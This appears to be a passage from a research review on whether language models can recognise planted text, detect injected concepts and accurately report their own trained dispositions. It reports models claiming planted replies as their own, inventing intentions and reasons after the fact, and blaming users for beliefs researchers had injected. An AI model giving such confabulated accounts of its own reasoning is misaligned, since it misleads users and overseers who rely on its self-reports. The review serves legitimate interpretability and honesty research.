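In Wu's test, the conversation always contained the true record. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a false one in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They collected everyday questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then wrote a reply in the model's name that took the opposite side, and added a user message asking for one final answer. In other versions, they planted only the opening of a reply or part of the model's reasoning. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

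Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35% of the planted text as not its own, depending on the version, and never denied writing text that was its own. In the version with a complete planted reply, it went back to its usual preference but still claimed the planted reply as its own in 28% of cases. Together, those two answers falsely imply that the model used to prefer blockbusters and then changed its mind, when it had favoured indie games all along.

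Models recognised planted text more by its style than by its content. When the researchers had a different model reword the planted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but were not consistently more likely to return to their own view. Opus 4.5 caught 95% of planted reasoning under the most favourable questioning, so results from the ordinary question understate its ability. When models were not asked, they hardly ever objected. Wang and colleagues also replaced single replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement.

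Spotting an odd passage is also different from recognising one's own work. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open reasoning models that someone might have edited their reasoning. The models detected edits only modestly better than chance, and did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. When the researchers told them that an irrelevant step had been added, the models could point to it in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases. They almost never found a step that the researchers had reworded or removed.

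In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open models answer simple factual questions and, as they wrote, replaced every "the" they produced with an unrelated word. The models reported a substitution in fewer than 0.1% of replies. Some replies called the odd word a typo in the user's question, and one model said it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B appeared to have written "Rowboat" after correctly giving the number of days in a week. It apologised and explained that it had meant to say "That's all!"

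Blaming a typo was a sensible guess, because nobody had warned these models about tampering and typos are a much more common cause of odd words. The apology is harder to excuse, because in it the model reported a specific intention. The words after each swap became harder for all 19 models to predict, which Cetoli takes to mean that every model registered the change internally. But a misplaced "rowboat" would probably disrupt a model's predictions in anybody's text, so this is weak evidence that a model can tell which words are its own.

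### "Did you mean to say that?"

Some models may be able to use more than the text to judge whether they meant a reply. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked several of Anthropic's Claude models to read a sentence and say what word came to mind. Lindsey wrote the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or if it was an accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

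That answer requires no self-knowledge, since anyone reading the exchange could see that "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore repeated the test using concept injection, which adds the pattern for a concept to a model's activations while it runs. Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" as the model processed the sentence, before the planted reply. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the model became more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread".

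The model also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Lindsey gives two examples from Claude Opus 4.1. In one, the model confidently gave a plausible explanation. In the other, the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it.

Injecting the same pattern after the reply, while the model processed the question about it, had no similar effect. This suggests that the model was comparing the planted word with its activations from before the reply, which reflect what it had been about to say. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

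Lindsey proposes a fairly modest mechanism, in which the model checks how likely the word was given its earlier activations. But this check uses information that a reader of the conversation would not have, unlike the text matching in Wu's experiment. The check can also go wrong without the model noticing. With the injection, the model claimed as its own a word that Lindsey had written, and invented a reason for it. The test covered only one word from one turn earlier, with a single form of question, so it is far from showing that a model could use such a check on an opinion it gave twenty turns ago.

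### When the model misreports what it was asked

A true record helps only if the model reads it correctly. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered the internal state of six open reasoning models without changing the text they were given. For example, the prompt might ask for a haiku about a cellphone, while the altered state led the model to treat the request as one about quarks. When the models had to repeat the request word for word, they named the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Ou could reliably score the poems of four models, and 99% of those poems were about the wrong topic.

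Ou then added warnings to the prompt. Even when the warning named the true topic, only 3% of the poems were about that topic alone, and the figure was no higher than 4% with any other warning. Some models wrote about both topics at once.

In one model, R1-Qwen-7B, 29% of the reasoning written after a warning explained the conflict by telling a story about the user. In one case, the user had asked for a haiku about blockchain, but the model's altered state favoured mitochondria. The model reasoned, "they probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", and then wrote about mitochondria. These stories became more common as the warnings became more explicit, rising from 8% of cases with only a warning that something was off to 33% with an instruction to reread the request and 46% with a warning that named the true topic.

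Ou also used the method to plant instructions, such as writing only in French. When a later message directly stated the real request, the model returned to English, but in its reasoning it treated the message as a change of course by the user, although nobody had changed their mind.

This resembles choice blindness because the models gave fluent reasons for a false premise. It might instead be a failure of perception. If the altered state made the prompt look like a request about quarks, the model was accurately reporting what it perceived. Ou argues against this reading because the same warning did correct the models when the wrong topic appeared in the prompt as ordinary text. That comparison shows that the altered state's effect was unusually hard to correct, but it doesn't quite settle whether the models misread the request or kept a false belief about it.

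The finding has other limits. Altering a model's state in this way requires access to its internals, so a user could not do it by typing. The models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the effect was weak in small trials on a model without reasoning training. Ou counted the stories about users in only one model. Finally, the models' mistakes were about a request, not their own views.

### Reasons for a choice that had not existed

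All these experiments involved a true history that the model could get wrong. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, studied a case with no such history. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and respond only "DONE". A later message asked which option they had chosen.

A person could pick a number and keep it in mind, but the model chose an option only when it named one. A model's state before it answers depends only on its weights and the text so far. The text was the same in every run, so the model could not have settled on option 3 in one run and option 7 in another before the question arrived. If it had settled on the same option in every run, its later answers should have converged on that option, but they were spread across all ten.

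Once an option was in the conversation, the models stuck to it in about 99% of continuations. When asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons for it. If chance leads one copy of a model to say 3 and another to say 7, each copy will explain its own number, even though the two were identical until they answered. Neither explanation can therefore describe earlier thinking that led to one number rather than the other.

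The question pushed the models towards giving a false reason. It required an answer beginning "I chose index N because", with the number filled in, so they had no way to say that they had made no choice. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would volunteer a false reason, but it does show that a model can come up with a specific and sensible reason entirely after the choice that the reason is supposed to explain.

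The models had no trouble reporting a choice that was written in the prompt. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When the prompt also supplied a reason, they repeated it. A model that reasons privately before replying could create a similar record by writing down its choice in that reasoning, but if the system removes old reasoning, the record would be gone when someone later asked about the choice.

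The same experiment gives a reason for caution when dating changes of view. When Shkolnikov asked at several points in a game which option the model had chosen, the answers kept changing. Luo and colleagues (2026) had seen similar changes and interpreted them as drift in the model's belief. When the prompt stated a choice, the drift almost disappeared. Someone who asks a model for its opinion at turn five and again at turn thirty could likewise mistake varying answers for a change of view. Putting each question to many copies would show whether the model had a stable view at turn five that could have changed.

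### How far the likeness to people goes

People and models both produce reasons to fit whatever choice they take to be theirs. Being credited with a choice can also affect their later views, as it did for the Swedish survey participants and for Gemma in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

A person in a choice-blindness experiment usually has no record to consult, while a model can usually reread its own words, which weakens the likeness between them. Wu's comparison of annotators with models is therefore uneven. Most of the annotators would probably have caught the swap too if they could have reread a paragraph they had written in favour of the other reply.

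People have a memory separate from the written record, so someone may remember never having written a letter, however good the forgery. A model has no such memory within a conversation. If a researcher plants the exact reply the model would have written, the model ends up in the same state as if it had written the reply itself, so it cannot tell the difference. It can recognise planted text only when it was unlikely to write that text itself, as with "bread" in Lindsey's test.

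A model can also consider the question again, which may be how Opus 4.5 returned to indie games. This works only while the view is unchanged. Once fine-tuning has changed the view, neither reconsidering the question nor rereading can reveal that a statement about the old view is false, so the model may be as easy to mislead about its past as the original GPT-4o was about having been fine-tuned.

Researchers do not seem to have tested this directly, though it would be easy. They could take a model that preferred the guaranteed sum before fine-tuning and now prefers the gamble. They would tell it in one fresh conversation that it used to prefer the guaranteed sum, and in another that it had always preferred the gamble, and each time ask whether that was right. A model that agreed with both statements would be doing no better than guessing.

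## Do accurate reports come from looking inward or from inference?

A model that correctly describes how training changed it may have some access to the change, or it may have guessed well. The difference matters because a guess will probably be wrong when training has an unexpected effect. Suppose a developer fine-tunes 100 assistants on customer-support dialogues, and afterward 90 of them refuse less often while the other 10 start refusing reasonable requests. If every assistant infers from general knowledge that such training makes models more compliant, 90 will be right. But the developer could have made the same guess without asking, and the wrong answers will come from the 10 assistants whose change most needed explaining.

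### Reading, simulating and theorising

If someone asks the risk-seeking model what it would do when offered a gamble, it might read one of its own internal states. This would require some pattern in its activations to represent its willingness to take risks and to influence what it writes about itself. It might instead simulate its answer by processing an imagined lottery much as it would a real one and reporting the option it would pick. Or it might rely on what it learned from text about AI models and answer that assistants tend to be careful.

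These accounts make different predictions once fine-tuning has changed the disposition.

| Source of the report | New disposition | Old disposition | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an internal state | Right if the state reflects the change and the model can put it into words | Right only if a trace of the old disposition survives | Right only if the training left a trace of what it consisted of |
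| Simulating an answer | Right as soon as the behaviour changes | Wrong, because the simulation runs on the new weights | No answer |
| Applying a theory of models | Much the same as before training | Whatever is typical of such models | The usual story about how developers train models |

A model could also combine these methods, for instance by simulating its present answer and then guessing its past one. Simulation is a serious alternative to looking inward as an explanation of how a model reports its present disposition. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that simulation could explain why GPT-4o's self-predictions partly followed its new behaviour in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

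### What an outsider could find out as cheaply

People seem to know some of their own states in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing their own behaviour. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea of privileged access to models in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Under their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about an internal state through a process that is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

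Song and colleagues were answering Comşa and Shanahan, who had proposed a looser definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). That definition required only that a report be accurate and that the state it describes help cause it. Song and colleagues object that it would count someone as introspecting if they woke up, looked at a thermometer that an experimenter had used on them while they slept, and concluded that they had a fever.

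Comşa and Shanahan's example was a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. Song and colleagues varied the temperature of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each to write a sentence and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They also varied the kind of sentence they asked for. The models nearly always answered "high" after a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than guessing in either case.

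Temperature may be an unfair test of introspection. Software applies the setting after the network has scored the possible next words, so the setting cannot affect the activations until the chosen words come back as input. A disposition learned in fine-tuning is in the weights and does affect the activations. The failure to report temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could report such a disposition, and the comparison with other models is more useful.

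A model's correct report of a changed view is no sign of privileged access if an outsider could learn the same thing with as little effort. For example, an outsider can discover that the cat-loving student prefers cats by asking for its favourite animal, which takes no more effort than asking it to describe its preferences. The random weights that Plunkett and colleagues trained into GPT-4o are a better test. Estimating each character's weights from behaviour took 50 choices, whereas the model could report them with moderate accuracy without making any.

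### Noticing an injected concept

The best evidence that models can read their own states comes from concept injection, because the experimenter changes a model's activations without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To find the activation pattern to inject for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and named the right concept.

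Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and depth in the network. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so a model relying only on a theory of what models are like could not have produced this pattern. The models also had to report the injection before the word appeared in their replies, so they could not have inferred it from those replies. The injections did not increase Opus 4.1's "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it would normally answer "no", so they were not simply making it more agreeable.

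The ability is narrow, though. The models often missed weak injections, and strong ones took over the reply. For example, an injection of "dust" led a model to describe a tiny speck of it. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that injections were possible. Only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. This second test is closer to the situation of a fine-tuned model, which usually has no warning that anything is different.

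*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how Gemma3-27B, an open model, detects concepts injected into its activations. The model does this mainly through two groups of features, which are recurring patterns in those activations. The first group, called gates, pushes the model towards answering "no" and is most active when there is no injection. The second group, called evidence carriers, contains hundreds of thousands of features that respond to disturbances in different directions. An injected concept activates some of the evidence carriers, which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "yes".

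To check this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the leading gates to their normal values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore help cause the report, but they matter less for naming the concept. When the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected something, the model named the concept 57.7% of the time with the gates left alone and 46.2% with them reset.

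Gemma acquired this ability during the later training that turned it into an assistant. Before that, it claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, false reports nearly disappeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. But later training may also hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a model that says it has noticed nothing may be repeating a denial it learned in training, like the ones Šekrst traced in smaller models.

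### Knowing that something is odd, but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections at the best depth, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any depth. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts, which suggests the models hadn't made out even part of those concepts.

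Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a person correctly senses that something is unusual but invents an explanation of what it is. A model that sensed a change in its views this way might correctly report that something was different, but then name the most typical change.

Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, it may not be looking inward. The researchers kept injecting the concept while Qwen wrote its reply, which made Qwen more likely to mention the concept even without looking inward. When they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen named the right concept far less often. Lindsey also kept injecting during the reply, so the same effect could explain some of the concepts Opus named correctly. It is a worse explanation of how Opus detected that a concept had been injected.

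In small models, apparent detection of an injected thought can be an artefact. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to answer "yes" by the same amount whether they asked about an injected thought or about whether humans can breathe underwater. They note that Lindsey checked for this bias in Claude and did not find it. To avoid the bias, they asked small models which of five sentences had received the injection. At its best setting, Llama-8B was right about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it had some information about its own activations.

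That information may be very easy to get, however. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B a similar task with nine sentences and trained a simple probe to find the injection from the model's activations. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. The finished base model, before any assistant training, scored 89.6%. Even in a network with random weights, the probe scored 37.2%. Finding such an obvious injection is weak evidence that a model could find a change that training had spread thinly across its weights.

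### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel separated the two claims by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations alone. Two open models that had detected real injections, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added text manipulation as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

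The models misidentified where a change came from, and identifying the source is a large part of explaining a changed view. They could have found the right answer by rereading the prompt, which contained the instruction. A model that confuses an instruction in its prompt with an alteration of its activations might also attribute to its training a change caused by something it had just read. This is only a possibility, because the experiment did not involve training.

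The models may still have some inner access despite this mistake, since Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing what produced them. Lindsey also has a partial answer for Claude. When Lindsey injected "bread" into a model's activations while it read an unrelated sentence, the model could often name bread as the word it was thinking about and still copy out the sentence exactly, so it had not confused the injection with the text. But telling a thought from a sentence is probably easier than telling which of two causes produced an obsession. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude because researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter its activations.

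Singh and colleagues also object that accuracy alone cannot establish introspection in a strong sense. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size could detect injections without representing anything about its own states. They want evidence of a separate process that represents those states, and they cite the work on Gemma as a first step. Gemma's mechanism is more complicated than a size threshold, since the size of the injected pattern does not explain which concepts the model detects. The mechanism could still be detecting only that activations are unusual.

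This kind of anomaly detection may miss a view changed by fine-tuning. An injected concept stands out because the rest of the network is normal. After fine-tuning, the new weights produce both the changed view and the activity it would be compared with.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components models use to report injected signals also help them report signals that arise without interference. However, those signals were low-level and much simpler than a view about gambling or politics.

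### Descriptions that fit any model

If a model describes itself by applying a theory, its description should fit other models about as well as it fits the model itself. *Strangers to Themselves* tested this with a cross-model baseline, which predicts a model's behaviour from that of other models. One test measured how often Llama-3.3-70B gave up correct answers in each school subject when a user pushed back. The other models' average rates correlated with Llama's at 0.37, while Llama's own predictions, made after it had seen the exact questions, correlated at only 0.20. Across all nine kinds of test and all the models, the baseline's correlation averaged 0.53.

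That comparison favours the baseline, which uses measured behaviour while the model has to predict. Its main value is in showing how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the baseline's correlation with the model's behaviour, and *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the measurement noise. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the other models' behaviour accounts for 44% of the predictable variation, and the other 56% is specific to this model. The researchers put this model-specific share at about 4% for capability, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, and at up to about 97% for tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow. A generic answer about capability is therefore nearly as accurate as possible, while in the policy tests a model with real self-knowledge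 could do much better than the baseline.

The models' predictions about themselves matched their own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (correlations of 0.27 and 0.25). When given records of their past behaviour, the models predicted themselves less accurately than Claude Sonnet 4 did as an outside analyst using the same records (0.19 compared with 0.28). After allowing for the baseline, the models' best-informed self-predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with their behaviour, so they contained a little extra information, though some of it could come from reading the questions well.

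These results cover both frontier and smaller models. When Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got better at predicting themselves, they also got better at predicting other models, which suggests a better general understanding of how AI assistants behave. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small gain in self-knowledge.

### The stated reason and the actual one

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models with 14 billion parameters. The models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software tools, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and durability. The researchers used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, and these estimates correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. But when a model named the attribute that had mattered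 most in a choice, its answer agreed with the estimates only 61.0% of the time.

To check whether the estimates or the models were right, Freedman and Toni ran removal tests on 314 cases where the two disagreed. Deleting the attribute the estimates favoured changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. So the models often named a real influence, but less often the main one. Disagreement was less common when one attribute clearly dominated, falling from 42.0% in the closest quarter of cases to 11.0% in the clearest.

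They also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. Those scores agreed with the estimates 61.3% of the time. Having just made the choice seems to have given a model no advantage in explaining it, as one would expect if models infer their reasons from the options in front of them. However, the fresh copy shares the original's priorities, so the comparison cannot rule out knowledge that both copies have.

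### What a theory of models cannot explain

Some accurate reports, such as GPT-4o's reports of its random weights, can't be inferred from any general theory. There is also evidence that a model can learn to explain its own workings better than other models can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, such as one that responds to the names of cities. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B learned to do this better than the other models, including the larger Llama-3.1-70B. In general, models did better the more they resembled the target. The advantage may only be that a model can more easily interpret activations encoded in the same way as its own. That would still be privileged access, but limited, because the researchers had to train the model and give it the features to explain.

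*Strangers to Themselves* suggests how its results could be compatible with evidence of inner access. While a model is answering a question, its activations contain information about that answer, but not the rate at which it would behave a certain way across hundreds of situations. That rate depends on how the weights would process each situation. A model might therefore read or simulate its answer to a single question but rely on a theory to estimate a rate.

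This would also explain why strong, uniform dispositions, like the risk-seeking of Betley and colleagues' models, seem easiest to report. If a model takes nearly every gamble, simulating one lottery is almost as informative as simulating a hundred. A single simulation would be much less informative for a model whose willingness to gamble had risen from 40% to 60%.

### When the report catches up with the behaviour

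*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, is the closest study of a model's self-reports while its dispositions change. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices by fictional characters with random preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues had done with GPT-4o, but saved checkpoints during training. The table shows correlations at two of these checkpoints.

| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
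|---|---|---|
| Choices compared with the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports compared with the model's own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model became able to describe its preferences long after it began acting on them, although the researchers never trained it to describe them. If it had relied on a theory of how typical models behave, its reports would not have become so accurate, because the preferences were random. It could more plausibly have inferred its preferences by simulating its own choices, but then its reports should have improved at about the same time as its choices. Simulation might still explain part of the delay, since working out five weights would take many simulated choices. The simplest reading is that the model had stored the preferences in a form it could use at first but not describe.

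The researchers found support for this inside the model. When they removed the trained changes one layer at a time, they found that the later checkpoint depended on changes 5 to 6 layers earlier in the network. They suggest that the parts of a model that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. Qwen3-14B had not learned to report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but when they then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became markedly more accurate.

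They also made 32 pairs of models whose choices closely followed the intended preferences. In each pair, one model reported its preferences accurately and the other did not. The components that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. This suggests that the accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices.

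A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters learned to report accurately without the delay. But the Qwen results mean that two models can behave alike after training even when only one can describe what it learned. A developer who wants a model to be able to report a new disposition might have to consider which layers to train, as well as which examples to use.
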